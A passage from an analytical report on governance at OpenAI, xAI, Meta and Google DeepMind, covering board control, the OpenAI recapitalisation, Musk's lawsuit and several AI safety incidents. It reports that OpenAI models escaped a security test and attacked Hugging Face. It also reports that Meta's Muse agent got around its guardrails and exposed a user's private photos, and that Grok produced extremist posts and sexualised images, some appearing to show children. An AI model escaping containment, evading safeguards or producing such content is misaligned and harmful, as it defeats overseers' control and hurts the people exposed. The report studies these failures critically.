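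The directors may have said so little to protect Murati, whom they had just put in charge. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her, so publishing the evidence could have exposed her. A detailed accusation might also have led to a lawsuit. Neither reason explains why the directors had no fuller account ready for senior managers or for Microsoft, the one partner OpenAI depended on for computing.

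### How much was money to blame?

The testimony supports part of the Harvard chapter's view that employees and suppliers who wanted profit defeated the board. Nadella said he tried to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. The American Bazaar reports that he also saw it as his job to help restore Altman. Without Microsoft's money and computers, 750 people would have had no single employer to move to together.

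But some people supported Altman for reasons other than money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed the letter because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to SarkariForms. Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. He denied having worried about the value of his shares that weekend, but this is hard for outsiders to check because his lawyer would not let him say what they were worth.

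McCauley had believed that OpenAI's structure would help it to resist pressure from investors. The structure prevented investors from voting the directors out, but not from helping the staff to leave. OpenAI exposed itself to that risk when it decided that it needed Microsoft's computers. Sutskever defended the decision at the trial, saying that without funding there would be "no big computer". Campbell accepted that commercial products needed a great deal of computing power, but said that the mission did not necessarily need it. If Sutskever was right, a board could not have avoided depending on a rich partner, though it might have avoided depending on only one.

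### A rushed decision on second-hand evidence

Sutskever now criticises how the board made its decision. He told the lawyers the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. His memo suggested that the directors speak to other people at OpenAI, but he knew of no attempt to do so. He had not questioned those people himself either, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him.

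The law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board hired in December 2023, reached a similar conclusion after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important partners or a chance for Altman to respond. WilmerHale also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever likewise recalled that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

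There was a case for secrecy before the vote, because only four of the six directors wanted Altman gone. If one of them had changed sides, the board would have split three to three and he would have stayed. The directors also had some reason to fear what he would do if warned. Fortune (2024) reports Toner's claim that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever's position complicates that story a little, because he thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper and at one point supported removing her himself.

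The directors no longer needed secrecy after the vote, and better preparation for the following morning might have helped. They could have secured Murati's support in advance and told Nadella shortly before the announcement. They could also have chosen a few examples to explain their decision that did not depend on confidential sources.

But even people who knew the evidence against Altman supported his return. Murati had supplied much of it, and Sutskever had written the memo. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati describes Altman as telling different people opposite things and at times deceiving her. She still wanted him to stay, and she pressed the board for its reasons. A clear explanation would not have won over someone who accepted the accusations but feared the company's collapse more. It might, however, have persuaded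 other employees not to sign the letter, which would have made a collapse seem less likely.

### Was the board wrong about Altman?

WilmerHale's conclusion is less favourable to Altman than his return suggests. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in dismissing him and that their public statement accurately described their reasons, although his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary leaves open whether dismissing him was a good decision.

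Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, also had an interest in its outcome. They owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that the old board had been right would have embarrassed them. Sutskever, however, knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The public cannot check the review for itself because OpenAI released only a summary of the report (OODA Loop, 2024).

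Toner's explanation at the trial was close to what the board had written in 2023. She described a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, Fortune (2026) reports. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, and she also mentioned complaints from two of his senior managers and his manipulation of board processes, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. To show how little the directors knew, she said they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reports. McCauley said the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what Altman told it. Altman denied under cross-examination that he misled people in business, DW reports.

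Four senior people have sworn that Altman was dishonest, or that they could not trust him, but they are not four independent sources. Toner and McCauley relied partly on Sutskever's memo, and Sutskever relied largely on Murati. Their accounts overlap less on Toner's account of what Altman did to her position on the board. All of them also had something to protect. Toner and McCauley were defending the most criticised decision of their careers, and Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which he thought was probably paying his legal fees.

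The accusation most relevant to misuse is among the least certain. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe, but he was assuming that the lawyer's account was true. Sutskever had included the matter in his memo, but he had only heard about it from Murati. He admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through OpenAI's safety panel or whether Altman had opposed a review.

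WilmerHale said that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, but the directors' loss of trust in Altman was still relevant to safety. They complained that they could not rely on what he told them, and a board in that position cannot know whether a model has passed its tests or what a customer may do with it. The directors could have lost trust in him without believing that any particular product was dangerous. McCauley testified that the stakes for safety were about to rise and that she doubted the board was exercising meaningful oversight.

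The evidence suggests the board had some basis for losing trust in Altman. Whether dismissing him was wise depends partly on who would have replaced him and how many people would have stayed at OpenAI. The jury did not have to decide that, because the case was about whether OpenAI and Altman had betrayed the charity's purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury found for both.

### How far the case applies to other boards

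The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board in 24 days, and its decision lasted. A drug company keeps its factories and patents when its managers leave. Novo Nordisk was also in trouble, whereas OpenAI's directors acted when the company was growing quickly and its staff were about to sell shares. A board that wanted to stop a profitable misuse of AI would probably be in the same position as OpenAI's board.

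A board that dismissed a chief executive for misusing AI might also have a much better argument than OpenAI's board did. OpenAI's employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. If the directors had shown them evidence that Altman was secretly selling a model to a violent government, or had trained it to obey him, many might have taken the board's side. The employees' letter of November 2023 can't tell us how they would have responded, because the board gave them no such evidence.

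Dismissing a chief executive disrupts a company more than delaying a release or turning down a contract. The smaller decisions give staff less reason to leave and directors more time to explain themselves. OpenAI's experience is therefore weak evidence that a board cannot overrule its chief executive on such matters. It is much stronger evidence that a company's charter is an unreliable guide to who can remove the chief executive when one supplier can offer jobs to the whole staff.

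## What control does OpenAI's nonprofit still have?

OpenAI's nonprofit still had legal authority over the business when Altman returned in November 2023. A year later OpenAI's leaders proposed to end that authority, but they dropped the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to choose the company's directors, but most of the foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board.

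### From charity to shareholder

The for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI created in 2019 capped investors' returns. Profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which also managed the subsidiary. The nonprofit reserved the right to govern AGI, which Microsoft's licence did not cover, so the nonprofit could have decided never to sell AGI. These details come from the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had urged the two attorneys general to block the restructuring.

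Investors had put about $14 billion into OpenAI by mid-2024, according to an article on the law firm Hanson Bridgett's website (2024), and a conventional company could have given them a quicker return. Some of them felt little pressure for a stock-market listing because OpenAI let shareholders sell privately. Employees had already sold more than $800 million in shares that way in a year. Nevertheless, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discusses a for-profit future that could give Microsoft more control*, Altman told shareholders that OpenAI might become a for-profit company outside the nonprofit board's control.

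The next two funding rounds made the change urgent. Investors who provided $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. In spring 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Together, the deals meant that OpenAI could lose more than $20 billion if the nonprofit refused to restructure, although neither deal gave investors a vote over the nonprofit.

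Under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, a public-benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October, and California's, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* that in February 2025, while trying to fend off a takeover bid from Musk, OpenAI considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights. In May, OpenAI withdrew its plan to end nonprofit control but confirmed that it would remove the profit caps. It completed a revised restructuring, which it called a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025.

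The exchange replaced everyone's old claims on profits with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% (then worth about $130 billion), Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The table below follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three arrangements.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
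|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the business | The nonprofit | The company's board | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints |
| What directors must put first | The mission | Nothing; they balance mission and profit | The mission on safety and security; otherwise they balance |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the Foundation's safety committee |
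| The nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity and all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% of the equity | 26% of the equity at closing, and a warrant |

The warrant entitles the Foundation to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not published enough about the warrant or the old caps for outsiders to judge whether the exchange was fair. Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with over half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. He reasoned that the profits the nonprofit gave up could be worth trillions if AGI succeeds.

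### What the two states obtained

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general can therefore go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission, even without owning shares. No public official has that power at an ordinary public-benefit corporation.

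The most detailed public terms are in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. They give the Foundation a special class of share, Class N, with the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds shareholder vote can too, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share had one vote, the other shareholders would have held 74% of the votes at closing. They would have needed about 90% of those votes to remove directors, and could not have reached that without Microsoft's. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

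The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in its Class N rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but no veto. Nobody can take control from the Foundation against its will, but the memorandum leaves its board free to give up control by giving up the Class N shares altogether.

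On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than Delaware law, which requires directors of other public-benefit corporations to balance the two. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain's campaign, called the rule and the authority of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

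The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over safety and security, in the memorandum's words. The chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

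### Which decisions count as safety decisions?

The stricter rule applies only to "safety and security issues", which OpenAI has not publicly defined, so whoever classifies a contract may also decide whether it goes ahead. For example, if directors treat a contract to sort a police force's camera footage as a safety issue, they have to ask whether it serves humanity, and the committee can block it. If they treat it as an ordinary sale, they can weigh the revenue against the harm, and the courts would probably leave their decision alone.

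A September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board describes the committee's authority in more detail, but it is not public. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to release it and to say whether the committee had reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. The coalition had earlier regretted that the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and the public interest can also conflict.

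Even under the stricter rule, a director could probably approve a risky product by arguing that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. An attorney general would struggle to prove that the director's real motive was the share price.

### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation had eight directors when the recapitalisation closed. Seven of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees of Anthropic's Trust, joined only the Foundation's board in September. Counting these appointments, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

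If the company's board approved a dangerous contract and the Foundation wanted to replace that board, it would need six votes for an ordinary majority. Kolter and Christiano could cast two of them. At least four others would have to vote to replace a board they sit on, and some might have to vote for their own removal.

OpenAI says in *Our structure* that it chose this arrangement "to avoid fragmented governance". This has some merit, since directors who see the company's accounts and plans are harder to keep uninformed than the board of 2023 was. But people can get this information without a vote on the company's board, as Kolter's and Christiano's observer seats show.

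The two boards also have different duties. Directors owe loyalty to the mission and the public when they act for the Foundation, but must also consider shareholders when they act for the company, except on safety. California requires them to take annual training in keeping these duties separate, taught in part by the company's own compliance officer. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

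Some directors also have business reasons to want OpenAI to prosper. Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among the ten directors in place before Christiano joined. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, financial companies that are both OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

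The Foundation's wealth gives even an unpaid, disinterested director a reason to hesitate before delaying a model. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake may have fallen to about 22% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, when investors valued the company at $852 billion. If a delay cut that valuation by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $9.5 billion on paper. That same month, the Foundation had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Directors are not allowed to consider the loss to shareholders, but they might reasonably worry about the medical research that the money could have paid for. The Foundation's warrant could make them more reluctant to delay a model, since it pays out only if the company grows very fast.

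Christiano's appointment was meant to help with independence, though it is unclear whether it fulfils California's condition. Under the memorandum, one "current" Foundation director, besides Kolter, had to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. Read literally, this required an existing director to leave the company's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum. The requirement in Delaware's published summary is only that two directors not serve on both boards, which Kolter and Christiano satisfy.

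Christiano is a more obvious choice for the safety committee than another chief executive would have been. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

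### How the committee has used its power

When the recapitalisation closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The dismissal of Altman counts against his claim, although its failure arguably supports it.

Better evidence against him came from Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody at the company had resisted. The attorneys general can cite this as proof that the committee does more than approve whatever executives send it. It is unclear from Kolter's account which models were late, by how long, or how much the delays hurt the company. Executives may have accepted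 them because they respect the committee or because a short delay did little harm.

A harder case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it was not required. OpenAI resumed such tests on 7 July, after the agents had crashed an internal server. The committee could not use its power to halt a release, because the models were still in testing. Its authority also covers development, but the public does not know whether anyone told it about the warning signs. OpenAI has since asked the committee to oversee the investigation.

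The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to give money away but had no chief executive. At the trial Taylor, the Foundation's chair, described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If he thinks of it that way, he may see little need for staff who could check the company's work. The Foundation could probably get such staff if it asked, since the company must supply, free of charge, the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree.

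Not For Private Gain said OpenAI may be in breach of three commitments: the mission-only rule, the support owed to the Foundation, and the independence of the company's board. The coalition opposed the restructuring from the start, and it has not proved a breach, because much of its case rests on what OpenAI has not disclosed. That lack of disclosure also makes the attorneys general's case hard to confirm. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. It would help if the company disclosed in these reports when the committee intervened and what it was told beforehand.

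### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued Altman, Brockman and the company, accusing them of stealing a charity and enriching themselves. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. He wanted OpenAI to return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and reverse the recapitalisation, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*.

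OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had come with no promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. They said he had himself pushed for a for-profit company, tried to control it and left when he failed. They also pointed out that he now owned a competitor, xAI.

The trial began on 27 April 2026, and on 18 May the jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. He said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found he had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

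The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, but it suggests why a private donor can struggle to challenge a gradual change. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 and dropped the profit caps in 2025. A donor may have little harm to show after the first step, but may run out of time to sue while waiting to see how far the change will go.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* described a separate appeal in July, by xAI over alleged theft of trade secrets. Unless Musk revives his own case, the two attorneys general remain best placed to enforce the Foundation's duties.

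### A listing, and votes for Altman

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, but said a listing "may be a while" because some plans were easier to carry out as a private company. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that OpenAI was also discussing a possible government stake with the Trump administration. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the need to focus on safety, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Without listing, OpenAI reportedly raised about another $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

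Selling ordinary shares to the public would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the equity but not its right to appoint directors, which comes from its Class N shares. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that this right, and the safety committee's contract, will survive a listing. Bankers or large investors might ask the Foundation to give up some of its rights in return for a higher share price, and most of the Foundation directors deciding whether to agree would also sit on the company's board.

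Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, Altman has no known block of special votes, and there is no public proposal to give him one. In 2024 there were reports that OpenAI had considered giving him a 7% stake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported that he told employees there were no current plans for a "giant equity stake". He reportedly took no equity in the recapitalisation. OpenAI would normally need written approval from the Foundation, on whose board he sits, to give him founder's shares with a vote on directors.

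## What happens where one founder or a parent company holds control?

Elon Musk at SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta have the voting control that Sam Altman lacks, and DeepMind belongs entirely to Alphabet, Google's parent company. No trust or nonprofit elects directors at SpaceX, Meta or Alphabet. Whoever holds control can adopt a limit on misuse without facing an internal veto, but can also abandon it later because nobody else has the power to keep it in place.

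### xAI's legal form and Musk's votes

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Peterson reported in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal* that this form let the company prioritize its effect on society. According to The Decoder, xAI also had to get an outside assessment of that effect every year and publish a report, neither of which Delaware requires.

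xAI gave up the status on 9 May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own founding purpose. It made no announcement. CNBC found the change in Nevada's records the following year, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, and as late as May 2025 xAI's own lawyers still called it a PBC in court. The change probably made little difference to what the directors could lawfully do, since benefit status leaves them so much discretion. But it freed xAI from the yearly assessment shortly before an outsider's report on Grok would have been most useful.

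xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled both buyer and seller each time, so SpaceX treats the deals in its accounts as transactions between companies under common control. He had about 85% of SpaceX's votes before it went public, Fortune (2026) reported. In its prospectus, SpaceX put his share after the June listing at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares. They did so in full, SpaceX (2026) later announced. Going public therefore cost him less than three percentage points.

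Pension funds and other large investors had objected to SpaceX's terms a few days before the listing, in the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Class B holders, of whom Musk is the largest, choose 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists. The Council wanted Class B's extra votes to expire after seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to extend them. It also objected to a rule requiring shareholders to hold 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf. That is $30 billion in shares for every $1 trillion that SpaceX is worth, whereas $2 million in shares is enough to sue to enforce the balancing duty at a listed Delaware PBC.

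The merger also gave governments more ways to put pressure on xAI. About a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 came from US federal agencies, so a quarrel over Grok could now endanger rocket launches and satellite contracts. Brazil's Supreme Court did something similar in August 2024, when it froze the local assets of Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, because of alleged offences by X. Musk controlled both companies, but SpaceX did not own X at the time. His votes protect him from investors, but his control of several companies also means that a government could penalise one for the conduct of another.

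### Three failures at Grok

A prompt change that made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. xAI said someone had bypassed its review of prompt changes, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The answers continued for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), before xAI reversed the change. xAI never named the person, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not explain what happened to the staff involved.

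xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, The Decoder (2025) points out. On that occasion an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Two such changes in three months suggest that very little stood between one engineer and a chatbot with millions of users. After the May incident xAI promised more checks on its staff and began to publish Grok's prompts, so that the public could comment on every change, as IT-Online reported.

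In July the company itself apparently changed Grok's instructions. Musk had complained that Grok repeated what the established media said, and xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Because xAI now published its prompts, journalists could read this instruction within days. Late on 7 July xAI also updated the code behind Grok's account on X. xAI said the update revived old instructions to be blunt, not to fear giving offence, and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

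xAI disabled the account's text replies about 16 hours after the update, once the posts had caused an outcry, and apologised on 12 July. It explained that the instructions had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. This time it did not describe the change as unauthorised. Publishing the prompts had helped outsiders to see what xAI was doing, but it gave them no way to stop it.

Grok's image tool caused harm for much longer. Around Christmas 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. It often complied, sometimes when the photographs showed children, because xAI had released the tool with filters too weak to prevent this. In early January Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which placed the responsibility on users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated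 from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations. On 14 January X announced that it would stop all users from using Grok to put real people into revealing clothes. By then the abuse had gone on for about three weeks. In February Reuters journalists could still get Grok to produce sexualised pictures of people even when they told it that those people had not agreed.

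SpaceX inherited the consequences and warned investors that inquiries into the images could make it lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). It set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), though this is a machine-written summary and the sum may also cover other lawsuits. SpaceX also admitted, as quoted by PC Gamer, that offering features such as Grok's "Spicy" mode may bring more lawsuits and regulatory attention. It described this as a continuing risk of its products, so it evidently thought the features worth having.

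Musk had the authority to end any of these failures with one order. The two text failures lasted hours, probably because an engineer can undo a prompt change in minutes and xAI gained nothing from a chatbot that praised Hitler. The image tool attracted users, and the company's first restriction left it available to people who paid. There is no public sign that a director of xAI or SpaceX intervened in any of the three.

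### What Meta's shareholders can change

Meta's shareholders can put proposals to a vote fairly easily, but Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes and can defeat any proposal he opposes. If 70% of the other votes support such a proposal, it gets about 27% overall (0.7 × 39%). SpaceX proposed to make it harder for its shareholders to put proposals to a vote. They would need to have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and solicited the holders of 67% of the votes, the Council of Institutional Investors noted.

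In 2019, by Business Insider's calculation, 68% of the votes held by outside investors were for replacing Mark Zuckerberg with an independent chair, but the proposal failed. A 2024 proposal asking Meta to report on the risk of misinformation from generative AI also failed. A shareholder proposal published by PRI would have Meta disclose the votes by class of share, which would show how often Zuckerberg overrules a majority of the other investors, but he can vote that down too. Even a successful proposal is usually only advice to the board, so winning these votes would have given outside investors a public rebuke to Zuckerberg more than a power to restrain him.

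### Meta's reversals on model weights

Zuckerberg has changed course twice on whether outsiders may download Meta's models. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week. That July it released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially. The weights came with a usage policy, but Meta cannot monitor what people do with a model on their own computers or take the model back.

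In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that open release is safer because more people can inspect the models for flaws and because it keeps power over AI from ending up with a handful of companies. This is a serious answer to the worry that a few executives decide who may use AI, since a company that publishes its weights gives up most of its control over who uses them. But people whom a careful company would have refused can then get the model too.

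A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Muse Spark, which replaced Llama as Meta's main model in April 2026, reaches customers through Meta's own products and servers. For example, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that version 1.3 came out in the company's coding tool and developer interface.

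Zuckerberg had left room for this change in 2024, when he said Meta would stop releasing weights if a model became capable of something that made release irresponsible. Safety may not have been the only reason for the change, since a company that has spent heavily on a model also has a commercial motive not to give it to competitors. For misuse, the motive matters less than whether the weights are released or withheld. Zuckerberg could still release Muse Spark's weights, but nobody can reverse the release of Llama 2. One person's control is more dangerous when a decision is permanent, because no later vote or change of leader can correct it.

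### The delay of Meta's Muse agent

On 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed launching Muse for several months to make it safer, without first asking its competitors to do the same. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post. He was referring to the Muse agent, an assistant that can send emails, book travel and sell a car on a person's behalf, not the Muse Spark models. Katie Paul reported for Reuters that Meta had postponed the agent in April and launched it on 8 September. Two weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, told Axios that the company had "not yet had to pause" any work over safety. Both statements can be true, because Meta delayed a product while it continued developing models.

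During those months Meta added protections such as a second agent that monitors what Muse plans to do and sometimes makes it ask permission first. Vishal Shah, a vice president, told Paul that the extra work had let Muse reach "the minimum bar". Meta both set that bar and judged whether Muse had reached it. In the week of the launch, an employee testing Muse asked it to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party. Muse got around its guardrails and exposed the employee's private photos. Meta still released Muse, at first only in the United States.

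The delay is still evidence of restraint, and Zuckerberg did not need to persuade a trust or win a shareholder vote to impose it. He argues that such restraint needs no special structure, since customers will not want agents that disobey them and companies can be liable for the harm their models do. This is plausible for an assistant that leaks its own user's photos, but much less so for deliberate misuse, where the customer, such as a fraudster, gets what he asked for and somebody else is hurt. Liability might protect the victims, but the case of Grok's image tool suggests that companies can end up paying long after the harm is done.

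The delay was also cheap for a company of Meta's size. If a hypothetical one million people would have paid $20 a month for the agent, the five-month delay cost Meta $100 million in revenue, whereas it expects to spend more than $130 billion on AI infrastructure this year.

### DeepMind's search for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As part of the sale, they asked Google not to use their technology for military purposes and to have an ethics board oversee it. In a 2019 article for 1843, The Economist's magazine, Hal Hodson reported that the two sides had signed an agreement giving this board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Google has never published the agreement or a list of the board's members.

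The board seems to have done very little. According to *Supremacy* (2024), a book by the journalist Parmy Olson, it met once, in 2015. Musk, a member, helped found OpenAI, a competitor, later that year.

DeepMind's founders then tried for several years to get the company its own legal structure. They considered structures used by nonprofits because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year and planned to have a council made up mostly of its own senior executives review DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory.

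DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with after the sale. Their position was much like that of Ben & Jerry's guardians, who had a contract but no votes, except that the founders also needed the owner's money every year. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion. The founders could have threatened to leave with their researchers, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but there is no public record of such a threat.

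Independence might not have protected the public better. It would have moved the decisions from Google's executives to a small group that DeepMind's founders had helped to choose. Its members might have kept the ban on military use, or dropped it when they needed a new source of money.

### Google's AI Principles

Google's clearest limit on misuse came from its own management in June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project called Maven. Sundar Pichai published AI Principles that listed uses Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The pledge had some effect. In December 2018 Google announced that it would not sell a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions, although competitors already sold one.

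On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI uses it had ruled out. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together, including on national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out any particular use. Alphabet's shareholders did not vote on the change, and no law required Google to consult anyone about it.

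Google's pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Pichai was chief executive throughout, so the departure of a careful leader does not explain its removal. Hassabis's part in the removal is more striking, because he had wanted a ban on military use in 2014 and in 2018 had signed a public pledge not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. He may have been sincere both in 2014 and when he changed his mind, since the war in Ukraine and China's progress in AI gave him new reasons. But anyone who had relied on the limit lost it whether or not he was sincere.

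### Restraint or reversal?

In the table below, "restraint" means a company held back or withdrew something that could do harm, even if it acted late. "Reversal" means it dropped a limit or commitment.

| Case | What happened | What control made easier |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's benefit status, 2024 | xAI dropped it without an announcement | Reversal |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | xAI undid an employee's change within hours | Restraint |
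| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | xAI loosened the instructions, then disabled the replies after 16 hours | Both |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | xAI restricted the tool after about three weeks | Restraint |
| Meta's model weights, 2023–26 | Meta opened access to its main models, then closed it | Both |
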